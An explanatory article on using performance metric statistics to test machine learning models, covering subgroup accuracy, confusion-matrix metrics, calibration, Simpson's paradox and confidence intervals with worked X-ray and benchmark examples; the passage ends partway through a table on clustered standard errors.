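# Using performance metric statistics to test the robustness of machine learning models and understand their behaviour

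## Validation, robustness and the limits of one average score

Before people rely on a machine learning model, its developers normally test it on examples with known answers and report the share it got right. Because that share is an average over all the examples, a model can score well and still fail often on one kind of input, under one condition, or in one run out of several. Testers use performance metric statistics to look for such failures. They compute the same score many times, on different data or under different conditions, and study how the results vary.

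### Models, test sets and validation

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. In training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to the answers supplied with a collection of examples, the training data. Testers then run the trained model on a test set, a separate collection of inputs with known answers. A performance metric is any number computed from the model's outputs on the test set to express how well it did. The simplest is accuracy, the number of correct outputs divided by the number of inputs. An output counts as correct if it agrees with the label in the test set, but labels can be wrong. ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022), an international standard for AI vocabulary, includes that caution with the term "ground truth".

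Validation is the check, before release, that a trained model meets the needs of its intended use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's risk framework, takes its definition from the quality standard ISO 9000, which calls for objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". A good score on conveniently available data does not meet that definition, so NIST wants accuracy figures to come with test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

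Engineers often mention validation and verification together, but they are different checks. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) describes validation as checking whether the system solves the right problem for its user, and verification as checking whether the developers built it to its specification. In its clinical example, testing whether the model reaches the accuracy a clinician needs is validation. If the clinician also needs explanations of the results, the developers specify a form for them, and testing that the system provides them correctly is verification. A model can pass verification and fail validation, for instance if the specification left out a type of scanner that the hospital uses.

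The word "validation" is a second source of confusion. Developers usually train several versions of a model with different hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not learn, such as the number of layers in a neural network. They keep the version that scores best on a separate portion of the data, which many of them call the validation set. The EU's AI Act uses the word in a similar way. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "validation data" as data for evaluating and tuning a system, and "testing data" as data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, uses the term "tuning data" instead in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, because "validation" already has a specific definition in US device regulations.

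If developers use one set of images to pick the best of twenty versions of a model, they partly pick the version that happens to suit those images, so its score on them is likely to be too high. For this reason, ISO/IEC define test data as disjoint from both the training data and the tuning data.

### Robustness and the domain of use

Robustness is the ability of a model to keep its level of performance when conditions change. The draft international standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 has the most detailed treatment of how to assess it statistically. The draft covers neural networks, the models behind most current image and language systems. ISO/IEC (2025) call an AI system robust if it can keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". The ballot on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, but ISO/IEC list it as still under development, so the wording may change.

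No finite test could confirm performance under all circumstances. NIST uses a less demanding phrase from another ISO/IEC document, "a variety of circumstances". The FDA definition refers to a target or specified level of performance under "different circumstances", and its examples include noisy data and deliberate attacks. In practice the draft is similarly limited, since it ties every assessment to a stated range of inputs and set of conditions.

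All these definitions concern maintaining a level of performance, however high or low. A model with 70% accuracy on every kind of input would be robust but useless for most purposes. Validation therefore has to establish that performance is both high enough and maintained. NIST notes that these two aims can conflict.

A model's domain of use is the range of inputs and conditions it is meant to handle. The ISO/IEC draft suggests describing it as a set of attributes with limits, some numerical and some not. For an X-ray model, these attributes could be the patient's age, the body part, the image resolution and the scanner type. The draft then divides robustness into two types, using speech recognition for German as spoken in Germany as its example.

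In-domain robustness concerns rare or difficult inputs that the system is supposed to handle. For example, a recording may have people talking in the background or come from a cheap microphone, or a speaker may use an English technical term that has become part of German.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness concerns inputs or conditions that typically lie outside the intended domain, such as Austrian German. Testing the system on Austrian speakers helps users know what performance to expect, but doesn't imply that the system was designed for those speakers. Under the draft, a change in proportions also counts as OOD. If the intended domain has equal numbers of male and female speakers but 80% of a customer's speakers are male, the observed performance can change even though each speaker is of a kind the system was built for.

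Machine learning researchers generally apply the term "out-of-distribution" to data from a different source than the training data, whereas the draft mainly distinguishes data inside the intended domain of use from data outside it. The same data can be classified differently under these two criteria. For example, a hospital can be within a model's domain of use even if none of its images were in the training data. The draft is not quite consistent, because its clause on in-domain robustness also describes "distribution-shift robustness", which it defines by comparison with the training data. A test report can avoid the ambiguity by stating, for each data set, whether it falls within the domain of use and whether it shares a source with the training data.

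### How an average hides a weak group

In an invented example, a neural network decides whether an X-ray image shows a certain disease. Testers run it on 2,000 images and it is right on 1,880, an accuracy of 94%. Each image's file records which scanner took it, and 100 images come from portable scanners, which staff wheel to the bedside of patients who cannot easily be moved.

| Images | Number | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
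|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanners | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70.0% |
| All others | 1,900 | 1,810 | 90 | 95.3% |
| Whole test set | 2,000 | 1,880 | 120 | 94.0% |

The model is wrong on three portable images in ten, and on fewer than one in twenty of the others. Overall accuracy barely registers this because it is a weighted average, in which each group counts in proportion to its size. Portable images make up 5% of the test set and the others 95%:

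overall accuracy = 0.05 × 70.0% + 0.95 × 95.3% = 3.5% + 90.5% = 94.0%

If the model did as well on portable images as on the rest, its overall accuracy would be 95.3%, so the gap of 25 percentage points between the groups lowers the average by 1.3 points. If the model got all 100 portable images wrong, overall accuracy would still be 90.5%, and if it got them all right, 95.5%. Performance on this group can therefore change the overall accuracy by at most five points.

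The same average could also come from a quite different model. A model with 94 correct portable images and 1,786 correct others would have 94% accuracy in both groups, and its total would again be 1,880. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) makes the general point about models that generate synthetic research samples, describing full-sample accuracy as a weighted average "dominated by its largest groups".

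In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial products on 1,707 chest X-rays at a Turkish hospital, 329 of them from portable machines, and used CT scans to confirm which abnormalities were present. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, the two tools were equally accurate over all the images, but on the portable images alone one had an accuracy of 78.0% and the other 66.8%. The tool that was less accurate on portable images found 72.3% of the visible effusions on standard images and only 44.7% on portable ones. The other tool went from 85.6% to 82.6%, a difference that chance could explain. Portable images are harder for both people and software to read, but that alone does not explain why only one tool did much worse on them. The comparison by type of image was exploratory, and the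 researchers did not correct it for the number of comparisons they made.

Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues advise hospitals to look at their own mix of images instead of relying on pooled estimates. For example, if half the images in a ward came from portable scanners and the accuracy in each group stayed the same, the invented classifier's overall accuracy would be 0.5 × 70.0% + 0.5 × 95.3%, or about 82.6%. This is the draft standard's change of proportions, and anyone who has the two group scores can work out its effect in advance, which is impossible from the overall accuracy of 94% alone.

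The meaning of the gap between 70% and 95.3% depends on why the testers measured it. ISO/IEC distinguish the analysis of performance from the assessment of robustness. Testers are analysing performance if they compare the two groups to learn how the type of scanner affects the model, perhaps to add more portable images to the training data. They are assessing robustness if they treat portable scanning as an adverse condition and check whether the model's performance stays within a limit they fixed beforehand. The measurements can be identical, and according to the draft the tools and methods are similar. The distinction is still worth keeping because testers have to name the condition before they assess robustness, whereas they can follow up whatever looks interesting when they analyse performance.

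For either purpose, the gap does not prove that the scanner is the cause. Portable machines are common in intensive care and emergency units, so their images show sicker patients, often in awkward positions. These differences may explain some of the 25-point gap.

### The table of results

The testers could find the weak group only because they had kept the result for each image. Nearly every statistic about robustness starts from such a record, which is simplest to picture as a table with one row per input and one column per condition or run. Each cell holds a 1 if the model was right and a 0 if it was wrong. A few rows for the X-ray classifier might look like this, with a second column for a copy of the model that the developers trained again from a different random start, and a third for the first model on blurred versions of the same images:

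| Image | Scanner | First model | Retrained model | First model, blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | Other | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0002 | Portable | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0003 | Other | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0004 | Other | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Write x(i, j) for the cell in row i and column j, and n for the number of rows. The accuracy in column j is then

A(j) = [x(1, j) + x(2, j) + … + x(n, j)] / n

For the first model, the 2,000 cells add up to 1,880, so A is 0.94. A subgroup's accuracy is the sum over its rows divided by the number of those rows. The performance drop under blur is A for the first column minus A for the third. Rows can also be averaged. An image with a 0 in every column is hard for the model under all conditions, while an image with a mixture of 0s and 1s has an unstable result.

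Two columns can have the same average but differ on many images. If the retrained model also scores 94%, each model is wrong on 120 images. These may be the same 120 images, or there may be no overlap, in which case the models differ on 240 images, 12% of the test set. Because the averages are equal in both cases, only a row-by-row comparison can distinguish them.

Besides the 1s and 0s, the table should hold the true label and the model's output, because other metrics depend on which kind of mistake the model made. It should also hold any attribute that might later define a subgroup. For tasks without a plain right or wrong answer, such as writing a summary, a cell can hold a graded score. For an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, the cell can record whether the agent completed the task.

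For language models, *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a shared format for such records. Each test sample gets its own entry, which identifies the sample, model and evaluation run, records the score, and can include notes such as subject or difficulty. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators routinely discard this evidence once they have the aggregate score, which leaves faults in the tests undetected. The researchers built a public archive, OpenEval, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. It stores the original item separately from the exact input the model received, so that later readers can see the condition under which each result was produced. The usual objections to releasing such data are that test questions may leak into future training data and that a common format takes effort to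 coordinate, but neither applies to a developer who keeps the table privately.

### Ways of obtaining many scores

One column of the table gives one accuracy. To get a distribution of scores, testers have to vary something, and there are five common choices:

- Subsets: scoring parts of the test set separately shows whether the model does worse on some kinds of input than on others.
- Resamples: drawing new samples at random from the data in hand shows how much the score depends on which examples happened to be in them.
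- Repeated runs: training or running the model again with a different seed, the number that fixes its random choices, shows how much the score depends on chance in the procedure.
- Perturbations: changing the inputs deliberately, for example by blurring an image or rewording a question, shows how much performance a known change costs.
- New sources: testing on data from another hospital, country or period shows whether the score holds away from where the training data came from.

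These checks require very different amounts of work. Testers can compute results for subsets and resamples of the test set from a column they already have, without running the model again. Perturbations and repeated runs each add a column, and a repeated run can take a lot of compute if it means retraining the model. A new source adds rows, which somebody has to collect and label.

The spreads also mean different things, so merging them into one figure would be a mistake. Resampling the 2,000 X-ray images gives a range of plausible values for the overall accuracy, which is the basis of a confidence interval. This range narrows as the test set grows. If the difference between 70% accuracy on portable images and 95.3% on the rest reflects a real weakness of the model, a test set ten times as large would make the estimate of that difference more precise but would not remove it.

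## What different metrics show about a model's errors

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. The hypothetical X-ray classifier is wrong on 120 of its 2,000 images, but its 94% accuracy does not show whether it missed disease or reported it in healthy patients. Other metrics count these two kinds of mistake separately, or use the scores behind the model's decisions. Each metric is sensitive to some faults and not others, so testers can often tell what has gone wrong by comparing several.

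### The confusion matrix

Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 images show the disease. The model gives each image a score between 0 and 1 and reports disease if the score is at least 0.5, a cutoff known as the decision threshold. A confusion matrix counts the results by true label and by output:

| | Model reports disease | Model reports no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 360 true positives (TP) | 40 false negatives (FN) | 400 |
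| Disease absent | 80 false positives (FP) | 1,520 true negatives (TN) | 1,600 |
| Total | 440 | 1,560 | 2,000 |

Four common metrics come from these counts:

| Metric | Formula | Value here | Errors that lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 360 / 400 = 90% | Missed disease |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 1,520 / 1,600 = 95% | False alarms, as a share of healthy cases |
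| Precision, or positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 360 / 440 = 81.8% | False alarms, as a share of positive reports |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 720 / 840 = 85.7% | Missed disease and false alarms |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is low if either is low. A model that reported disease on every image would have 100% sensitivity and 20% precision. Their ordinary mean is 60%, but F1 is 33%.

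*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 metrics and advises against using F1 for medical predictions. F1 leaves out true negatives, and its value depends on which class is called positive. If "no disease" were the positive class here, F1 would be 96.2% instead of 85.7%. This advice does not extend to tasks such as finding lesions within an image, where there is no sensible way to count true negatives.

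### The effect of prevalence

Prevalence is the share of cases that have the condition, 20% in this test set. In a screening programme it might be 2%. Among 2,000 screening images, 40 would then show the disease, and with 90% sensitivity the model would find 36 of them. With 95% specificity it would also raise a false alarm on 98 of the 1,960 healthy images. Precision would be 36 / 134, or about 27%, so nearly three in four positive reports would be wrong, although the model has not changed. In general:

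precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

F1 would fall from 85.7% to 41.4%, while accuracy would rise slightly, to 94.9%. A program that always reported "no disease" would have a higher accuracy, 98%. Testers therefore need to calculate precision for the prevalence they expect in use. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may change if screening finds disease earlier, when it is harder to see.

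### Thresholds and ranking

All the metrics so far depend on the decision threshold. Lowering it raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, and the best compromise depends on how harmful each mistake is. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data on 894 women. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours and 164 of 460 benign ones. A doctor who uses this threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Net benefit, one of the metrics the reviewers recommend, includes that exchange rate. With n patients and threshold t:

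net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t) = 414 / 894 − (164 / 894) × (1 / 9) = 0.44

Advanced surgery for every woman would have a net benefit of 0.43, so at this threshold the model helps only a little.

Ranking metrics require no threshold, because they depend only on the order of the scores. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one:

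AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (positive cases × negative cases)

For example, if three diseased images have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two healthy ones have 0.5 and 0.1, the diseased image scores higher in five of the six diseased-healthy pairs, so AUROC is about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Average precision is another ranking metric. To compute it, testers rank the cases from highest to lowest score, calculate the precision at each positive case, and average these values. Unlike AUROC, it depends on prevalence.

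A model can rank cases well and still give useless probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the model's AUROC at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Of the images to which it gives an 80% probability of disease, about 80% should show disease. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), testers sort the predictions into bins by stated probability. In each bin they take the absolute gap between the mean probability and the share of cases in which the event occurred, and then average the gaps, weighted by bin size:

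ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |mean probability in bin − observed share in bin|

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, could predict which problems it would solve, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked it to choose open conjectures in geometric analysis to which it assigned at least a 50% chance of success, state a probability for each, and then attempt them. It solved nine of the 87 clearly stated problems that were still open when it made its forecasts.

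| Stated probability | Problems | Mean forecast | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

ECE = (42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 = 0.513

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

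Brier score = Σ (p − y)² / n

The model's forecasts of whether it would solve each problem had a Brier score of 0.351. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 for every problem would have scored 0.25. The forecasts were more useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

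ECE changes with the choice of bins, and it can be zero for a model that gives every case the same probability, equal to the prevalence, even though such a model can't distinguish positive cases from negative ones. The Brier score combines calibration and ranking in one number, so a poor score could come from either. It also depends on prevalence. A model that always predicts the prevalence scores 0.25 when half the cases are positive and about 0.01 when 1% are, so Brier scores are hard to compare between data sets with different prevalence.

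### Locating a fault with several metrics

When performance changes between two data sets, the metrics that moved and the ones that did not can narrow down the cause:

| What changed | AUROC | Sensitivity and specificity | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The condition became rarer | Same | Same | Falls | Usually rises |
| All scores moved up or down | Same | Move in opposite directions | Usually falls | Usually rises |
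| Scores separate the classes less well | Falls | At least one usually falls | Usually falls | May stay the same |
| Probabilities became too extreme, on the same side of the threshold | Same | Same | Same | Rises |

A stable AUROC with a falling F1 often indicates a misplaced threshold, but a change in prevalence produces the same pattern. Testers can distinguish the two causes by checking sensitivity and specificity.

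A classifier's F1 can fall on new data while its AUROC stays high, either because prevalence has changed or because the decision threshold no longer suits the data. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) found both causes in classifiers that label news articles as fake or real. He trained them on topics where 46% of the articles were fake and tested them on other topics, where 12% were. A simple linear model's F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807, while its AUROC was still 0.987. When Verma removed real articles from the test set until 46% were fake again, F1 rose to 0.943, so most of the loss came from the change in prevalence. The F1 of DistilBERT, a small neural language model, fell from 0.999 to 0.259. It caught nearly all the fake articles but also labelled about 77% of the real ones as fake (sensitivity 99.9%, specificity about 23%). Its AUROC was 0.965, and the best possible threshold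 would have raised its F1 to 0.802. Finding that threshold requires labelled articles on the new topics, which a user may not have.

Average precision dropped by 5.2 points for the linear model and 12.9 for DistilBERT. Some of that drop may come from the smaller share of fake articles, because average precision depends on prevalence, but Verma treats all of it as a loss of ranking ability.

A change of medical scanner can also shift a model's scores. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* tested mammography software on two manufacturers' machines. AUROC was 0.93 on one and 0.92 on the other, but the same threshold gave sensitivities of 90.1% and 81.8%. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, realigned a breast cancer model's scores on new scanners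 with its scores on the original one, without using any diagnoses. On one scanner this raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. The realignment preserves the order of the scores, so the index had been low because the threshold didn't suit the new scanner's scores.

A new threshold does not always solve the problem. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) found that with one threshold for all devices, a commercial system detected 90.5% of cancers on Siemens machines and 65.7% on Philips machines. With separate thresholds, it detected 87.8% on Siemens and 77.1% on Philips. Only 35 women in the Philips group had cancer, so the Philips percentages are imprecise, but the researchers suggest that some devices may be unsuitable for the system.

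A fixed threshold can also distort a comparison between two models. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes an apparent F1 gain of 0.089 on diabetes data, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The gain disappeared once the researchers used the original data to choose a separate threshold for the baseline model.

If a model is accurate but poorly calibrated, its confidence is misleading. If the X-ray classifier attached 99% confidence to every answer, a user would expect 20 errors in 2,000 images and get 120. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. Five models had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random with 25% confidence, some of them despite reasonable accuracy. The researchers also stress that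 the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this is weak evidence because that model and the best-calibrated one both had a Brier score of 0.103 after rounding.

A model's predicted probabilities can also get worse even when it ranks cases as well as before. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), the AUROC of three credit models did not fall on later data, but their Brier scores worsened by almost 0.05.

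When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, which had predicted too few cancers, its Brier score improved, but its accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got worse. Recalibration raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, and accuracy gives an unnecessary operation the same weight as a missed cancer.

### Micro-averages, macro-averages and Simpson's paradox

Many models choose among several classes or look for several conditions at once. A macro-average is the mean of the metric's values for each class, so every class counts equally. A micro-average is calculated from the combined counts for all classes, so common classes affect it most. In the X-ray example, the model is right on 90% of diseased images and 95% of healthy ones. The macro-average, also known as balanced accuracy, is 92.5%, and the micro-average is the overall accuracy of 94%.

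The choice between micro- and macro-averaged F1 can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose one model has an F1 of 0.90 on a condition with 100 cases and 0.20 on a condition with five, while another has 0.80 on both. If each model makes as many false positives as false negatives, the first has the higher micro-averaged F1 (0.87 to 0.80), and the second has the higher macro-averaged F1 (0.80 to 0.55). *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) describes a similar reversal between scores averaged over samples and the same metric computed on the pooled data. It adds that training a model to improve the average can make the pooled score worse.

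In Simpson's paradox, a comparison that holds within every group reverses in the total. Suppose another hospital tests a second X-ray model on its own 2,000 images, half of them from portable scanners:

| Images | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Portable scanners | 70 of 100 (70.0%) | 750 of 1,000 (75.0%) |
| All others | 1,810 of 1,900 (95.3%) | 970 of 1,000 (97.0%) |
| Whole test set | 1,880 of 2,000 (94.0%) | 1,720 of 2,000 (86.0%) |

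The second model is more accurate on both kinds of image but eight points less accurate overall, because its test set has more of the difficult kind. If both models had been tested on the same images, a model that was more accurate on both kinds would also have been more accurate overall, because each kind would have had the same weight in both totals.

*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) retells the well-known case of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but most of the departments the paper shows accepted women at a higher rate than men. Men and women had applied to the departments in different proportions.

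### Summarising a set of scores

Testers who compute one score per class, subgroup or run need a way to summarise the set. CXR-LT 2026, a competition for chest X-ray models, provides an example. In its first task, models looked for 30 findings in 1,400 images. The organisers, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, ranked the teams by mean average precision (mAP), the macro-average over the findings. The 30 scores of the two leading teams have these summaries:

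| Summary | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.585 | 0.483 |
| Median | 0.567 | 0.488 |
| Lower quartile | 0.356 | 0.200 |
| Upper quartile | 0.847 | 0.749 |
| Standard deviation | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Minimum | 0.129 | 0.013 |

A few extreme scores can determine the mean. Five findings, including emphysema and pneumothorax, account for about 98% of team A's lead, and over the other 25, team A's mean is 0.542 and team B's is 0.539. On hydropneumothorax (air and fluid together around the lung), team A scored 1.000, team B 0.013 and another team 0.167. With a single positive image, average precision is 1 divided by that image's rank, so these scores would be consistent with one positive image that the three teams ranked first, 77th and sixth. A difference of a tenth of a point in mAP may therefore depend on a few patients.

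The median is the middle score, and extreme values hardly affect it. For the same reason, it can hide severe failures: team A's median would still be 0.567 if its 14 lowest scores were all zero. Other quantiles describe a chosen part of the distribution. For example, a quarter of the scores lie at or below the lower quartile, but the quartile does not show how far below it those scores fall.

The standard deviation measures how far scores spread around the mean, not how high they are, so a model that scored 0.2 on every finding would have a standard deviation of zero. The minimum, called the worst-group score when the set consists of subgroups, is the weakest result, which for Team B is its score on hydropneumothorax. The minimum depends on a single score, often from the smallest group, and tends to fall as testers add more groups.

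### Stability on other subsets

Dong and colleagues also scored the models on smaller subsets to see whether the results would hold. They report that the order of the teams stayed largely the same, and that mAP and AUROC were more consistent than F1. But in their published figures for the first task, F1 changed least on unaltered images, by an average of 0.017 across the six teams, compared with 0.030 for AUROC and 0.078 for mAP. The team ranked third by mAP moved up to first, while the order by F1 changed only in a near-tie for second place. F1 was already low for most teams, so it had less room to fall.

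The 300 images in this subset came from the training data, so the teams' models may have learned from them. Five of the six teams' models had a higher mAP on the subset than on the real test set. The subset is therefore poor evidence of how either kind of metric behaves on new data.

The second task required models to recognise six conditions without labelled training examples, and the subset for this task was 200 images from the development set. The leading team's model had an AUROC of 0.776 and an F1 of 0.114 on these images. After the organisers rescaled and shifted the images and added noise to some of them, AUROC was still 0.716, but F1 was zero because the model did not correctly identify any cases of the six conditions at the fixed threshold.

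## How uncertain a single score is

The X-ray classifier was right on 1,880 of its 2,000 test images, a score of 94%. A different 2,000 images from the same source would contain a few more or fewer hard cases, so the score would probably be slightly different. Testers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%.

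### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose the classifier has a true accuracy p over all the images that could have been in the test set, and the n test images are a random, independent sample of them. Each cell in the results table is then 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. Its mean is p, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

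The variances of independent cells add up, so the number of correct outputs has a variance of np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error (SE) is the square root of the result:

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

Nobody knows p, so testers use the observed accuracy A in its place. The standard error is then √(0.94 × 0.06 / 2,000) = 0.0053, about half a percentage point, for the whole test set and √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points, for the 100 portable images. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error requires four times as many images.

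### Wald, Wilson and bootstrap intervals

The central limit theorem implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The Wald interval applies this directly:

A ± 1.96 × SE

The overall accuracy is therefore 94.0% ± 1.0 points, and the accuracy on portable images 70.0% ± 9.0 points.

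The Wald interval uses a single standard error, calculated from the observed score. The Wilson interval uses a separate standard error for each possible true accuracy p, and includes every p for which the observed score is at most 1.96 of those standard errors away. With z = 1.96, its two ends satisfy

(A − p)² = z² × p(1 − p) / n

which rearranges to a quadratic equation:

(n + z²)p² − (2nA + z²)p + nA² = 0

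For the portable images this is 103.84p² − 143.84p + 49 = 0, and the solutions are 0.604 and 0.781. As a check, if the true accuracy were 60.4%, the standard error would be 4.9 points, and the observed 70% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true value. The general solution is

p = [A + z²/(2n) ± z × √(A(1 − A)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation:

1. Draw 2,000 rows at random from the results table, with replacement, so that some rows occur several times and others not at all.
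2. Compute the accuracy of this new sample.
3. Repeat both steps, for example 10,000 times, and sort the accuracies.
4. Remove the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the remaining values is the interval.

The model itself stays the same throughout, whereas retraining it on resampled data would measure something else. The three methods give similar results here:

| Images | Accuracy | Wald | Wilson | Bootstrap |
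|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 94.0% | 93.0% to 95.0% | 92.9% to 95.0% | 93.0% to 95.0% |
| Portable scanners | 70.0% | 61.0% to 79.0% | 60.4% to 78.1% | 61.0% to 79.0% |

Even the top of the range for portable images is far below the overall score, so chance in the choice of images can't plausibly explain the weak result. But 100 images are too few to show how serious the weakness is. The model might be wrong on anywhere from just over 20% to 40% of portable images.

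### Why the normal approximation fails for small tests

The Wald interval is unreliable when the test is small, especially if the true accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 95% is tested on 20 images. It has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting all 20 right, in which case the estimated standard error is zero and the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%. Over all possible results, this nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 64% of the time. A lucky sample raises the score and also shrinks the estimated standard error. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

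Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often different kinds of interval contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each they simulated 200 tests at each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow in small tests, because resampling cannot produce kinds of case that the original sample missed. The researchers accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions, but deliberately give no exact minimum.

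They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for a single accuracy. The Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester assumes about the accuracy before seeing any results. If the tester assumes that every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the updated distribution, or posterior, after S correct and F wrong outputs is Beta(1 + S, 1 + F). This is Beta(71, 31) for the portable images. The middle 95% of that distribution, called a credible interval, runs from 60.4% to 78.1%, the same as the Wilson interval to one decimal place. Unlike a confidence interval, this credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the prior is right.

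A third alternative, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage. This makes the interval wider, at 60.0% to 78.8% for the portable images.

The simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they tried other distributions, the method's coverage generally remained at least as good as the normal approximation's.

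Metrics that are not simple averages need other formulas. For F1, the researchers derive

SE = √[F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN)]

For the X-ray classifier, which has an F1 of 85.7%, this gives a standard error of 1.3 points and an interval of 83.2% to 88.2%. That is more than twice as wide as the interval for accuracy, because the 1,520 true negatives do not contribute to F1. This formula also relies on the normal approximation. For small test sets, the researchers prefer to draw many plausible confusion matrices from a Bayesian posterior and calculate F1 for each one.

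### Related test items and clustered errors

All of these intervals assume that the test items are independent, but in many test sets they are not. If two X-ray images show the same patient, whatever made the model fail on one may also make it fail on the other. Reading tests for language models have several questions about each passage, and some multilingual tests contain the same question in ten languages. A group of related items like these is called a cluster, and each item after the first usually adds less information.

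The clustered standard error allows for this. Testers subtract the overall accuracy from each result, add up these differences within each cluster, and square each cluster's total. Then

clustered SE = √(sum of the squared totals) / n

The clustered standard error is about the same as the ordinary one if results within a cluster are unrelated. If they are always identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. For example, if every patient had two X-ray images and the classifier was always right on both or wrong on both, the 2,000 images would give as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The standard error would rise from 0.53 to 0.75 points, and the interval would widen to 92.5% to 95.5%.

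Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared the two standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM consists of school mathematics questions in several languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
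|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
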